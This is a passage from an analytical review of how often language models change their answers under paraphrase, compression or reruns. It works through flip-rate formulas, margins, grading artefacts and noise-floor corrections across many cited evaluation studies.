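Rabanser and colleagues turn the complaint about averages into a framework for testing agents. They borrow it from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill, and where a good average performance doesn't satisfy regulators. They divide reliability into four properties and propose twelve measures for them:

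- Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under identical conditions. The measures cover the outcome, the sequence of actions and the resources used.
- Robustness is whether performance holds up when conditions change. The measures cover faulty tools, altered data formats and reworded instructions.
- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence indicates when it will fail.
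- Safety is how often the agent breaks its constraints and how much harm results.

Capability, meaning how often the agent succeeds, stands apart from all four.

Most of the studies above would count as tests of robustness in this scheme, because they change the input. The distinction is useful because an agent can have one property without the other. Suppose a customer service agent always grants a request for "a refund" and always refuses a request for "my money back". It would pass any test that repeats the same message but fail one that switches between the two phrases. Another agent might approve three out of five identical refund requests, whatever the wording. The first agent's sensitivity to wording and the second's randomness need different repairs.

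Whether a consistency measure is separate from capability depends on how it is calculated. Suppose two agents both succeed 60% of the time. One always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks, and the other succeeds on three out of five attempts at every task. On Rabanser and colleagues' measure of outcome consistency, the first agent scores 1 and the second scores 0.04, despite their equal accuracy. Their measure for reworded instructions does not achieve this separation, because it is the ratio of accuracies described earlier. It therefore misses flips that cancel, although the framework is meant to show what averages hide.

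Rabanser and colleagues don't treat consistency as good in itself, since a brainstorming tool should produce different ideas each time. How much reliability an agent needs also depends on who checks its work. A programmer who reviews every suggestion from a coding assistant can tolerate one that fails unpredictably on a tenth of tasks, but the same failure rate may be unacceptable in an agent that issues refunds without supervision.

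They also answer the objection that reliability is redundant because a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway. They accept this for a model that is always right, since it would give the same right answer every time. But current agents are far from that point on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. For an imperfect agent, they argue, it matters whether the failures stay on the same tasks. If they do, and the tasks can be identified, the agent's owner can fix the failures or route those tasks to a person, as the company with ten bad answers did. The owner has no fixed set of tasks to work from if the failures change from one run or wording to the next.

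## The view that flips are close calls and follow from accuracy

A model may answer a question correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another because it gives two options nearly equal probability. If it gives one option 51% and the other 49%, almost any change to the input could swap them, and the swap would reveal little beyond the model's uncertainty. If most flips are like this, they result from limited knowledge, and the way to remove them is to make the model more accurate.

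The best arguments for this view come from researchers who don't defend it. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, worked out how accuracy limits flips, but they recommend reporting consistency alongside accuracy because accuracy alone is incomplete. Dutta and colleagues traced flips in compressed models to small margins and also want developers to report flips.

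### How accuracy limits the flip rate

Srikanth and colleagues studied reasoning problems with two possible answers. In one problem, a woman throws a ball down a bowling alley. The model is told that the ball fell into the gutter first and must judge whether this makes a strike more or less likely. The researchers collected 7,782 human-written paraphrases of 1,000 problems and asked how often a model would get two paraphrases of the same problem both right or both wrong.

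Take a single question and imagine all the ways someone could have worded it. Let θ be the share of those wordings that the model answers correctly, and pick two wordings at random. The model gets both right with probability θ² and both wrong with probability (1 − θ)². The chance of equal correctness is the sum:

θ² + (1 − θ)² = 1 − 2θ(1 − θ)

Averaging over all questions, with E standing for the average, gives the formula of Srikanth and colleagues:

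P(equal correctness) = 1 − 2E[θ(1 − θ)]

The remaining probability is the expected flip rate, F = 2E[θ(1 − θ)]. A question with θ = 0.5 flips half the time, one with θ = 0.9 flips 18% of the time, and one with θ = 0 or θ = 1 never flips.

Accuracy A enters because it is the average of θ. Multiplying out, E[θ(1 − θ)] = A − E[θ²]. The variance of θ, which measures how much θ differs between questions, is E[θ²] − A². Substituting one into the other gives:

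F = 2A(1 − A) − 2Var(θ)

A variance can't be negative, so the flip rate can't exceed 2A(1 − A). It reaches that maximum when every question has the same θ, and it is zero when the model gets each question either always right or always wrong.

| Accuracy | Highest possible expected flip rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 48% |
| 80% | 32% |
| 90% | 18% |
| 95% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 2% |

Srikanth and colleagues illustrate the range with imaginary models that are all 80% accurate. One gets every wording right on four questions out of five and every wording wrong on the fifth, so it never flips. Another gets four wordings out of five right on every question, and it sits at the ceiling of 32%. (The 32% assumes a large pool of wordings. If only five exist and the two picked must differ, four of the ten possible pairs contain the wrong answer, so the rate is 40%.)

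The ceiling is lower than the limit set by the two accuracies alone. In the example of 1,000 questions, accuracies of 80% and 79% allowed a flip rate of up to 41%, but only if the model never missed the same question twice. Failure on one wording would then have to make success on the other more likely, which doesn't happen when both wordings are picked at random from a common pool. With interchangeable wordings, the ceiling in the example is 32.6%.

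This arithmetic supports only part of the claim that flips follow from accuracy. A model that is 99% accurate can rarely flip, so raising accuracy far enough does solve the problem. But the minimum flip rate is zero at every accuracy. Srikanth and colleagues trained a simple word-counting classifier that was right on about 52% of the problems in one dataset and never flipped, presumably because it always gave the same answer. Every model they tested flipped less than its accuracy would have allowed. Below the maximum that accuracy allows, the flip rate depends on how many questions have an intermediate θ.

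### How much of the variation comes from wording

The same formula shows how much of the variation in a model's marks comes from wording and how much from some questions being harder than others. Score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The variance of these scores is A(1 − A), and it splits into two parts:

A(1 − A) = E[θ(1 − θ)] + Var(θ)

E[θ(1 − θ)] is the variation between wordings of the same question, and Var(θ) is the variation between questions. The flip rate F is twice the variation between wordings, so wording accounts for F / [2A(1 − A)] of the total variation, which is the flip rate divided by its maximum at accuracy A.

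Pooling the example's 2,000 answers treats the two wordings as interchangeable. The model got 1,590 right, so A is 79.5% and the total variance is 0.795 × 0.205 = 0.163. The wording part is half the 15% flip rate, or 0.075. Wording accounts for 0.075 / 0.163, or about 46%, of the variance in correctness, and differences between questions account for the other 54%. The relative negative flip rate calculated earlier, 0.48, is close to the wording share because it also compares the observed flips with those that independent answers would produce.

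Of the model's 410 wrong answers, 150 (37%) were on questions that it answered correctly in the other wording. The 46% figure is therefore not the share of errors that come from wording.

The formula also underestimates disagreement when θ is estimated from only a few wordings, because it counts cases where the same wording is picked twice. With two wordings per question, scoring each question as θ = 0, 0.5 or 1 and putting those values into the formula gives 0.0375, half the correct figure. The error shrinks as wordings are added, to about an eighth with eight wordings. Srikanth and colleagues estimated θ from seven or eight paraphrases per problem on average, so their figures slightly understate how often two different paraphrases disagree.

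The wording part also includes any randomness in the model's answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) applies the same decomposition to repeated answers, separating prediction noise, where a model answers the same question differently on different runs, from data noise, which comes from having a limited sample of questions. If the model in the example sampled its words at random, part of the 46% would be prediction noise rather than an effect of the wording.

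### Why gains and losses should balance

For a question with a given θ, the chance of a right answer followed by a wrong one is θ(1 − θ), the same as the chance of a wrong answer followed by a right one. Two interchangeable wordings must therefore produce equal expected numbers of correct-to-wrong and wrong-to-right transitions, for any model and any flip rate.

This makes the stability of average accuracy less surprising. If neither wording is special, gains and losses roughly cancel whether or not the model has a defect, so the cancellation is not evidence either way. The 80 losses and 70 gains in the example fit this pattern, since with 150 flips, chance alone typically moves each count about six away from 75.

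An imbalance that persists as more questions are added means that the wordings are not interchangeable. The model may have been trained on one of them, or the paraphrases may be harder to understand than the originals. All 13 models that Faghih and colleagues tested on GSM8K had lower average accuracy across the wordings than on the original. If the original were just another wording, some models should have scored higher on it and some lower. Results on TruthfulQA were closer to that pattern, with eight models losing accuracy and five gaining. The models' results are not independent, however, because all 13 received the same paraphrases, and a clumsy set could have lowered every score.

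The comparison has to use the average accuracy across wordings. A majority answer combines the answers to many wordings and can be more accurate than the answer to any one of them, so the rule about equal gains and losses doesn't apply to it.

*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026) provides experimental evidence that familiarity with a wording can be enough to change a model's answer. The researchers trained one small model on English text and another on the same text translated into Spanish and back, which changed the phrasing but kept the content. On a school science question about fossils on a mountain, the model trained on the original text chose the right answer, "The mountain was covered by water", while the other preferred an option about a colder climate. When the researchers compared the options in their most probable phrasings, which for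 the right answer was "The mountain was submerged", both models chose correctly.

The researchers also trained matched English and Spanish models. Across these experiments, standard scoring showed gaps of more than two points between models trained on the same content, and allowing several phrasings reduced the gaps to under one point. These results show only that a benchmark's original phrasing can favour one model over another. They don't explain the losses on GSM8K, because the researchers reworded the answer options and not the questions.

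Some of the answers that changed in this study were close calls that a familiar phrase in the original options had hidden. On a question about speed at depth, a model correctly preferred "They slow down" to "They speed up". When the options became "Their speed decreases" and "Their speed increases", their log-probabilities were −8.2 and −8.1, so the model narrowly chose the wrong one. Across the benchmark, rephrasing helped wrong options slightly more than right ones, and the English model's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 70.4%. Such an imbalance can arise even among close calls if a change in phrasing pushes many nearly tied answers the same way.

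### Margins in compressed models

A θ near 0.5 can come from a model that is nearly undecided on every wording of a question, or from one that is confidently right on half the wordings and confidently wrong on the other half. Telling these cases apart requires the margin on each answer.

Dutta and colleagues measured margins in their study of compressed models. They began by asking why about as many answers changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right, when there seemed to be two reasons to expect more losses. Models usually have more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. Also, on a question with four options, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, but only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer makes it right.

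They argue that compression disturbs the probabilities slightly, which can swap the top two options only if they were already close. Wrong answers tend to have smaller margins, so more of them change. The next table gives their results on MMLU. The last two columns show how many answers changed under one 4-bit compression method.

| Model | Average margin, right answers | Average margin, wrong answers | Right answers that changed | Wrong answers that changed |
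|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b chat | 71.5 points | 49.3 points | 12.8% | 19.9% |
| Llama2-13b chat | 72.0 points | 43.5 points | 8.7% | 16.9% |
| Llama2-70b chat | 75.8 points | 43.4 points | 5.0% | 13.2% |
| Yi-6b chat | 72.0 points | 36.3 points | 10.3% | 23.9% |
| Yi-34b chat | 82.4 points | 46.9 points | 6.0% | 19.4% |

Wrong answers change at a higher rate than right ones, but that isn't quite enough for the right answers gained to match the right answers lost. Suppose Llama2-70b had answered 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. It would lose 5.0% of those, or 30, and change 13.2% of its 400 wrong answers, or about 53. If the changed wrong answers landed on the other three options at random, only about 18 would become right. To match the losses, 30 of the 53, or 57%, would have to become right.

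Counts from Dutta and colleagues imply that when a model changes a wrong answer, it lands on the right one a good deal more often than chance would predict, though they suggest the odds are only slightly better than random. On MMLU, there are 43 changes from one wrong answer to another for every 100 flips between right and wrong. If half of those flips are gains, then 50 of 93 changed wrong answers became right, or 54%. So when a model's wrong answer is prone to change, the right answer is often its second choice.

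An average margin of 43 points is large, and most wrong answers in the table did not change. The close-call account applies to the minority of answers with small margins. It also depends on the disturbance being small. Another compression method, SmoothQuant at 8 bits, changed 36.4% of Yi-34b's right answers and 55.2% of its wrong ones, far too many for all of them to have been nearly tied.

The account does explain why easier benchmarks show fewer flips. The 4-bit method in the table flipped answers on 8 to 16% of MMLU questions but only 3 to 6% of questions from PIQA, an easier test of physical common sense. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites related evidence from Proskurina and colleagues, who found that 4-bit compression lowered the probability of the right answer most on questions where the original model had low confidence.

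This evidence doesn't establish that the model lacked knowledge. Srikanth and colleagues measured correctness instead of confidence because low confidence can have more than one cause. The model may not know the answer, or it may know the relevant fact but fail to understand the question. Both can produce the same small margin, but only the first fits the claim that flips are a by-product of missing knowledge.

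### From the size of a disturbance to the number of flips

If flips come from small margins, their number should be predictable from how far the probabilities moved. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) counts any change in a model's most probable next token as a flip, whether or not the final answer changes. The study covers 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 open models.

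Its main measure is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. Suppose a model gives three options 45%, 40% and 15%, and its compressed copy gives them 42%, 43% and 15%. The changes are 3, 3 and 0 points, so the total variation is 3 points, and the top two options have swapped.

Felicio proves that a flip requires a total variation of at least half the margin between the top two options. The second option's gain and the leader's loss must together cover the margin, and neither can exceed the total variation. An answer with a 5-point margin can therefore flip when 2.5 points of probability move, but one with a 40-point margin needs at least 20. This result is the strongest support for the view that flips are close calls, because it holds for any disturbance, including a change of wording.

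The number of flips then depends on how many margins lie near zero. Suppose 1,000 answers include 10 for each percentage point of margin near zero, and a disturbance moves every margin by 4 points, half up and half down. About 40 answers have margins under 4 points, and the half that move down, about 20, will flip. A disturbance twice as large would flip twice as many. Felicio's approximation has the same form but measures margins as differences in log-probability. It sets the flip rate equal to the density of margins at zero times the average size of the shift, divided by two. Dividing by two is justified because compression pushed small margins down almost exactly as often as up (the median share of downward shifts was 50.4%).

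In practice, flips were nearly proportional to total variation. The median ratio was 1.05, and 95% of the copies fell between 0.89 and 1.29, so an average total variation of 3 points meant that about 3% of top tokens changed. Compression studies more often report KL divergence, another measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities. Dutta and colleagues found that KL divergence and flips ranked compressed models on MMLU almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.981. But KL divergence grows with the square of a small disturbance, and Felicio found that the number of flips corresponding to a given KL divergence varied fourfold across models and texts.

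Neither measure shows whether the flips help or harm. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, separate the two questions with an identity. If V questions out of N flip and a fraction f of those flips are gains, then:

new score = old score + V(2f − 1) / N

In the 1,000-question example, V is 150 and f is 70/150, which gives the one-point loss. The researchers tested 28 compressed copies of a Qwen model and 41 of Devstral, a model specialised for programming. Among the copies whose quality stayed close to the original's, the rank correlation between KL divergence and the number of flips was 0.94 for Qwen and 0.55 for Devstral. The correlations between KL divergence and the share of gains were only −0.14 and −0.41, and neither was statistically significant. Each result is based on 16 or 17 copies, so the tests could have missed a moderate correlation.

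With the badly damaged copies included, the correlations with the share of gains became −0.70 and −0.86, so larger disturbances came with mostly harmful flips. Margins may explain this. A small disturbance can flip only near-ties, where wrong answers are overrepresented, while a large one can also flip answers with wide margins, which are mostly right. Gains and losses in compressed models therefore balance only when the compression is mild.

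Two changes that disturb a model's outputs by about the same amount can move its accuracy in opposite directions. Felicio compares two ways of deleting weights from Gemma-3-4B that produced the same KL divergence and nearly the same rate of changed tokens. One lowered the model's accuracy on GSM8K by 33.3 points, while the other raised it by 4.8 points.

### Whether uncertainty predicts flips when the input changes

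Compression studies keep the question fixed, so they don't test this account on changed inputs. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) tests it with a model that answers questions about medical images. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. The researchers computed it from one wording of a question and used it to predict whether the answer would flip under paraphrase. In about 82% of pairs of one question that flipped and one that didn't, entropy was higher on the one that flipped.

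Errors and flips were also concentrated in the same questions. When the researchers excluded the 20% of questions with the highest entropy, the error rate fell to 3.3%, down from 8.6%, and flips became about half as common (5.7%, compared with 12.1% before). One would expect this if both come from questions the model is unsure about.

Another result from the same study fits this view less well. Before the researchers retrained it for stability, the model was 78.7% accurate but flipped on 74% of predictions. Retraining reduced the flip rate to 13%. At the original accuracy, two interchangeable wordings can produce a flip rate of at most 33.5%, so the 74% presumably counts a change on any of several paraphrases, or else some paraphrases were harder than the originals. The paper concludes that accuracy and stability under rewording are distinct properties, and the large drop after retraining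 does suggest that much of the flipping was avoidable.

Zhang and colleagues, who put meaningless text in front of benchmark questions, used GPT-5.4's answers to 1,690 questions to test whether uncertainty predicts the size and direction of the resulting change. They measured uncertainty as s(1 − s), where s is the share of right answers over repeated runs of a question without the added text. This is the same expression as θ(1 − θ), except that θ is calculated over different wordings.

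Uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the squared change in accuracy, but much of that was an artefact. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, its accuracy on two sets of 20 trials will typically differ by about 16 points through luck alone, whereas it won't differ at all if the model is always right. Accuracy therefore seems to change more on uncertain questions even when the added text has no effect. Calculating uncertainty and change from the same trials inflates the correlation further.

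When Zhang and colleagues removed the problem by using separate trials for the two quantities, the correlation fell to 0.21. Because each estimate rests on few trials, even a perfect relationship would have produced a correlation of only about 0.43, so 0.21 is weak but not negligible. The correlation was still 0.21 when they measured changes in log-odds, which corrects for probabilities near 0% or 100% having less room to change. In simulations where the text shifted every question's log-odds equally, the correlation stayed between −0.02 and 0.04. Answers to uncertain questions are therefore easier to change, but most of the difference between questions in how easily their answers change has some other source.

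Uncertainty was almost unrelated to whether the added text helped or hurt. This fits the view that flips are close calls, but it is weak evidence for it. The uncertainty measure is s(1 − s), where s is how often the model answers a question correctly, so it is 0.16 for questions the model gets right either 80% or 20% of the time. Accuracy has more room to fall at 80% and to rise at 20%, so the changes would tend to cancel under almost any theory.

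The kinds of error are harder to explain by chance. Zhang and colleagues had a language model compare right and wrong answers on the questions where GPT-5.4's accuracy changed by more than 20 points. If the added text only flipped close calls at random, the errors it removed and the errors it introduced should be of similar kinds. On MMLU-Pro, calculation mistakes made up 36.8% of the errors removed and 61.6% of those introduced, while answering a different question from the one posed made up 21.1% and 6.3%. The percentages imply only about 19 improved and 38 degraded questions, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, there were about twice as many large losses as large gains, and a larger share of the losses involved calculation mistakes. This suggests that the added text made GPT-5.4 worse at calculation as well as changing answers that were already in doubt.

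## The view that much inconsistency comes from the measurement

Researchers infer a flip from a changed mark, but marks can change for reasons that have little to do with how a model handles wording. These include altered questions, strict graders, and randomness that makes a model's answers vary between runs on identical input. Some measures of inconsistency also come out above zero when two sets of answers differ only by chance.

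Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that sensitivity to wording "may be more an artifact of evaluation than a flaw in the models". They base this argument on how answers are graded. Researchers who document the other measurement problems mostly treat them as errors to correct, and still find some inconsistency after correcting them.

### Paraphrases that ask a different question

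If a paraphrase changes "how many apples are left" to "how many apples did she sell", a model that answers both correctly will seem to flip, because the answer key still has the answer to the original. To see how often this happens, Faghih and colleagues had five annotators judge whether pairs of questions meant exactly the same thing. The next table shows how often the annotators disagreed with the automatic checks. It also shows the share of questions whose label changed between the original wording and the majority answer.

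| Benchmark | Pairs checked | Disputed pairs | Label changed, GPT-4.1 | Label changed, Qwen3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 460 | 3.1% | 13.9% | 21.8% |
| TruthfulQA | 232 | 2.0% | 9.1% | 23.1% |
| GSM8K | 380 | 7.6% | 3.1% | 11.4% |
| MATH-500 | 180 | 5.4% | 4.9% | 11.9% |

On the two maths benchmarks, disputed pairs are more common than GPT-4.1's changes of label, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because one counts pairs and the other counts questions. Each GSM8K question had 8.4 paraphrases on average. If 7.6% of paraphrases were faulty and the faults fell at random, about half of the questions (1 − 0.924^8.4 = 49%) would have at least one. GPT-4.1's results conflicted across wordings on only 15% of GSM8K questions, so faulty paraphrases could have caused every conflict. They are less likely to change the majority answer, because one bad paraphrase among eight can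 do that only when the vote is close.

The stricter filter described earlier gives a more direct estimate. Requiring GPT-5's approval as well cut the share of disputed pairs on GSM8K from 7.6% to about 2.3%. If the remaining disputed pairs cause as many label changes per pair as the removed ones did, faulty paraphrases account for about half of GPT-4.1's label changes, 40% of GPT-4o's and 70% of GPT-4.1-mini's, but only 6% of Llama-3 8B's. Label-change rates for GPT-3.5 and Qwen3 0.6B rose slightly under the stricter filter.

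Faulty paraphrases could also explain much of the drop in average accuracy on GSM8K, described earlier as a possible sign of memorised wording. If every disputed paraphrase were faulty, about 7% of the variants would be faulty, counting the original as a variant. GPT-4.1 got 94% of the original questions right, so faulty variants could lower its accuracy by at most about 6 points, and it fell by 4.3. To explain that whole drop, two thirds of the disputed paraphrases would need to have a different right answer, which seems high but not absurd. Llama-3 8B lost 6.4 points, of which faulty paraphrases could explain at most 5.3. The factual benchmarks had fewer disputed pairs and also smaller or less one-sided changes in accuracy, as we would expect if faulty paraphrases contributed to the drop.

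These estimates depend on the annotators being right whenever they disagreed with the automatic checks. But annotators also make mistakes, and some harmless paraphrases will fail a standard as strict as "exactly the same thing".

### Questions that divide people too

A question can be unclear before anyone rewords it. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies, using 100 texts from each. Thirteen language models, the three researchers and a group of crowd workers sorted the texts by the same written rules. Except for one older model, the models agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

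The models also disagreed with one another most on the texts that had divided the researchers. When Nakamura and colleagues clarified a vague set of rules, people agreed more with one another and with the more capable models. They conclude that a mismatch with a human label is often a sign of an ambiguous text or rule, and that researchers shouldn't automatically count it as the model's error.

This study compares different models on one set of instructions, so it bears only indirectly on flips, which are changes within one model across wordings. If a text supports two readings, a small change in wording could plausibly switch a model from one to the other, and the resulting answer would be defensible even if it was marked as an error.

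Zhang and colleagues tested something closer to this in their study of meaningless added text. They had three language models flag questions that have several reasonable readings or lack necessary information. One example is a request for the covariance of two lists of numbers, which has different answers under the sample and population conventions. No model flagged about 58% of the questions, and all three flagged 5%. The number of flags had a correlation of 0.02 with the size of the change in GPT-5.4's performance and −0.01 with its direction.

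The two results don't necessarily conflict. Whether a speech counts as treating climate change as a security threat is a matter of judgement, while most benchmark questions have a settled answer. Ambiguity probably causes some flips in classification work, but there is little sign that it causes many on exam-style questions. (Language models supplied the flags, since few people could judge graduate-level questions in every field, and they may have missed ambiguities that matter.)

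### Graders that reject right answers

Many researchers grade by fixed rules because it is inexpensive. On multiple-choice questions, they often compare the probabilities the model gives to the options and count the most probable one as its answer, without having the model write anything. On open questions, a program searches the reply for an answer in the expected form. Both methods can fail when a new instruction leads the model to express the same answer differently.

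Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, using twelve versions of the instructions. The versions differed in wording, option labels and how they asked for a reply, but the question stayed the same. The researchers graded the replies both by rule and with a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was given the question, the right answer and the reply.

The grading method made an enormous difference for some models. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, rule-based grading put Gemma-2 9B anywhere between 25% and 90% accuracy depending on the instructions, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the language model as judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper gives the corresponding range as 17 points, which is too wide for that standard deviation over twelve values and is probably a misprint for 1.7.)

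Model rankings were also steadier with the judge than with the rules. Across pairs of instructions, the average rank correlation for the four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, and from 0.15 to only 0.50 on the harder GPQA. Good rules can work as well as a judge, however. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the correlation was about 0.96 with either method because the rules already recognised different forms of the same expression.

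Rewording a request can drastically change the format of the answer. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, tested five small models at temperature 0 on 150 requests, each with five rewritten versions. When a request called for a bare label or a single choice, the models often answered the rewritten versions in conversational prose. Only about 22% of these replies contained the right label anywhere. The other 78% or so fell outside the set of allowed answers, so even a program that searched the whole reply for the right label would have marked them wrong.

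Maiti and Chowdhury, in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, measured changes in the answer separately from changes in its format. They had eight open models sort 4,000 news items into four categories and reply in JSON. Qwen2.5-7B produced valid JSON 98.6% of the time with the original instructions but only 31.2% of the time with one paraphrase, even though it chose the same category as before in 94.1% of cases. In one example it correctly labelled a story as sports but left out the brackets around a list, making the whole reply invalid.

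The rule used to extract a model's final answer from its working can greatly affect its score. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only this rule on GSM8K, and reported accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%, so at least a third of the answers were marked differently. A strict rule might accept only a number that follows a set phrase, and so miss an answer written as "that leaves her with 18 eggs".

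In a follow-up on the same model, Singh compared five changes to the testing setup with the effect of compressing the model. Each setup change altered between 0.84 and 1.59 times as many marks as compression did on average, and changing the extraction rule altered the most. The follow-up used one small model and a few hundred questions, but it suggests that two studies with different setups could disagree about flips even if they tested the same model.

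One reply from those who regard inconsistency as a defect is that a change of format is a real failure for anyone whose software reads the model's output. A program written to read a category will break if it receives a paragraph, even a correct one. This is a fair point about reliability, but such a failure doesn't show whether the model can answer the question correctly.

The stronger objection is that Hua and colleagues' main measures are averages, so a standard deviation of 0.5 points doesn't show that individual answers stayed the same. Their check with human graders does address individual answers. For each benchmark, people marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all twelve versions of the instructions.

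| Benchmark | Model | Same mark under all twelve versions | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2 | 86% | 0.77 |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2 | 80% | 0.73 |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma-2 | 52% | 0.67 |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% | 0.73 |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% | 0.79 |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% | 0.79 |

Hua and colleagues read this as evidence that instructions barely affect correctness. But on 27% of all the questions, at least one version of the instructions changed whether the answer was marked correct, and format can't have misled the human graders very often.

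The last column gives Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. For right-or-wrong marks, it equals 1 − F / [2A(1 − A)], where F is the flip rate between two versions and A is accuracy. The fraction is the share of the variance in correctness that comes from wording, as derived earlier, so wording accounts for 21% to 33% of the variance on these benchmarks. Gemma-2 was about 90% accurate on ARC-Challenge, so two versions of the instructions would give different marks on roughly 4% of the questions, far below the rate found with rule-based grading.

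The main studies behind the defect view don't use crude grading rules, and Zhang and colleagues had a language model grade every answer. Such graders also have faults. When Hua and colleagues repeated the ARC-Challenge grading with GPT-4o-mini, most results barely changed, but the standard deviation for Gemini's answers was 0.5 points with one grader and 2.0 with the other.

### Runs that differ on the same input

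At any temperature above 0, a model may answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Suppose it has a probability p of answering correctly in one wording and q in another. If it answers each wording once, the marks differ with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). If it answers the same wording twice, they differ with probability 2p(1 − p) for the first wording and 2q(1 − q) for the second. Subtracting the average of these two from the first expression leaves:

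(p − q)²

The flip rate between wordings minus the noise floor is therefore the average squared difference between the two probabilities. If p is 80% and q is 60%, the two wordings get different marks 44% of the time, while reruns of a single wording do so 40% of the time on average. Wording accounts for only the remaining 4 points, one eleventh of the total, even though a 20-point loss of accuracy is a large effect.

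Setting the temperature to 0 removes the randomness from sampling, but the output can still vary because of rounding. For example, a machine that keeps three digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gets 100, because it rounds after each step. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Language models add very many numbers, and the order affects the last digits of the result.

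Rounding only partly explains the variation, according to *The Token Not Taken* (2026). The same calculation done in the same order rounds the same way every time, so the order must change for the result to vary. The paper cites He and collaborators at Thinking Machines Lab, who trace the variation to companies processing many requests together in batches. The size of the batch can affect the order of the additions, so a user's answer may depend on how many other people are using the service.

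The resulting differences are tiny. As *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, they change the chosen word only in close calls, when the top two candidates have nearly equal scores. But each word influences the ones after it, so a single swap early in a long answer can lead to a different conclusion.

*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that answers could change even when each request was sent alone rather than in a batch, if the server reused stored work from an earlier request with the same opening text. Reusing that work changes how much of the request the machine processes at once, which changes the rounding. The paper also cites a study in which scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the software running the model changed.

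Published rates of variation at temperature 0 differ widely, partly because studies count different things. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini produced different text on about a quarter of exact repeats, and Llama-3.1-8B on fewer than a tenth. Different text may still contain the same answer, so these figures are higher than the rates at which answers flip. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites findings by Atil and colleagues that accuracy varied by ten per cent or more across repeated runs.

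At the other extreme, Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, reran a small model with different batch sizes and orderings, and none of its 2,294 decisions changed, so the true rate of changed decisions is very probably below 0.15%. The model scores all of a question's options in a single step, at high numerical precision, so it generates no long text in which a small difference could grow.

Answer length probably explains much of the contrast. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) concludes that numerical variation affects a model less if it writes short answers or gives most words a probability near 0 or 1. If rounding changed one word in 10,000, about 0.1% of ten-word answers would change, compared with about 10% of 1,000-word answers. A noise floor measured on one-word answers therefore doesn't apply to long chains of reasoning.

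Run-to-run variation may have caused some of the conflicts that Faghih and colleagues counted, since they used the OpenAI models through a commercial service they did not control. But the models they ran on their own machines, with the same decoding rule, were often less stable than the OpenAI models, so rounding on busy commercial servers can't be the main explanation for the pattern.

Engineers can make repeated runs of a prompt identical by writing software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. This eliminates flips between reruns, but the flips that remain may still occur where the model scores two answers almost equally, because a change in wording can reverse their order.

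### Measures that luck pushes above zero

Repeating each question many times gives better estimates of p and q but creates a different problem. The chance differences between two sets of 20 trials, described earlier, cancel out in the average change but not in a measure that ignores the sign of each change, such as Zhang and colleagues' instability.

Looking only at the questions with the largest drops makes the problem worse. If a model had a 50% chance of answering every question in a benchmark correctly, with or without the added text, the 10% of questions with the largest drops would appear to lose about 28 points on average by chance alone. Real benchmarks contain many questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong, so the effect is smaller but still present.

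Zhang and colleagues estimate its size with a bootstrap, a method that draws new samples from data already collected. It uses only the answers given without the added text:

1. Take the 20 marks for one question, say 16 right and 4 wrong.
2. Draw 20 marks from them at random, putting each one back before drawing the next. These stand in for the trials without added text.
3. Draw ten groups of two marks from the same 20 in the same way. These stand in for the ten added texts, with two trials each.
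4. Subtract the average of the first draw from the average of the second. Any difference is luck, since both draws come from the same marks.
5. Do this for every question, then calculate instability and worst-tail degradation as if the data were real.
6. Repeat everything 1,000 times. The average result is the noise floor, which the researchers subtract from the observed figure.

For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, the correction looks like this, in percentage points:

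| Measure | Observed (95% interval) | Noise floor | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instability | 6.7 (5.5 to 8.2) | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| Worst-tail degradation | 36.8 (28.8 to 44.8) | 10.6 | 26.2 |

Luck accounts for nearly a third of both observed figures. It accounts for most of the instability of gpt-oss-120b on GPQA, where the observed value is 6.6 and the noise floor is 5.3. The 95% interval for the observed value (5.2 to 8.2) includes the floor, so the model may not have been unstable on GPQA at all.

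Zhang and colleagues say the correction is approximate. It removes too much when the added text has a large effect. If a question's accuracy truly falls by 50 points, luck puts some measurements above 50 and others below, but their average stays near 50, so there is no excess to subtract. When a model gets 20 answers out of 20 right, every bootstrap resample contains only right answers, even if the model would fail once in 50 tries, and this makes the floor slightly too low.

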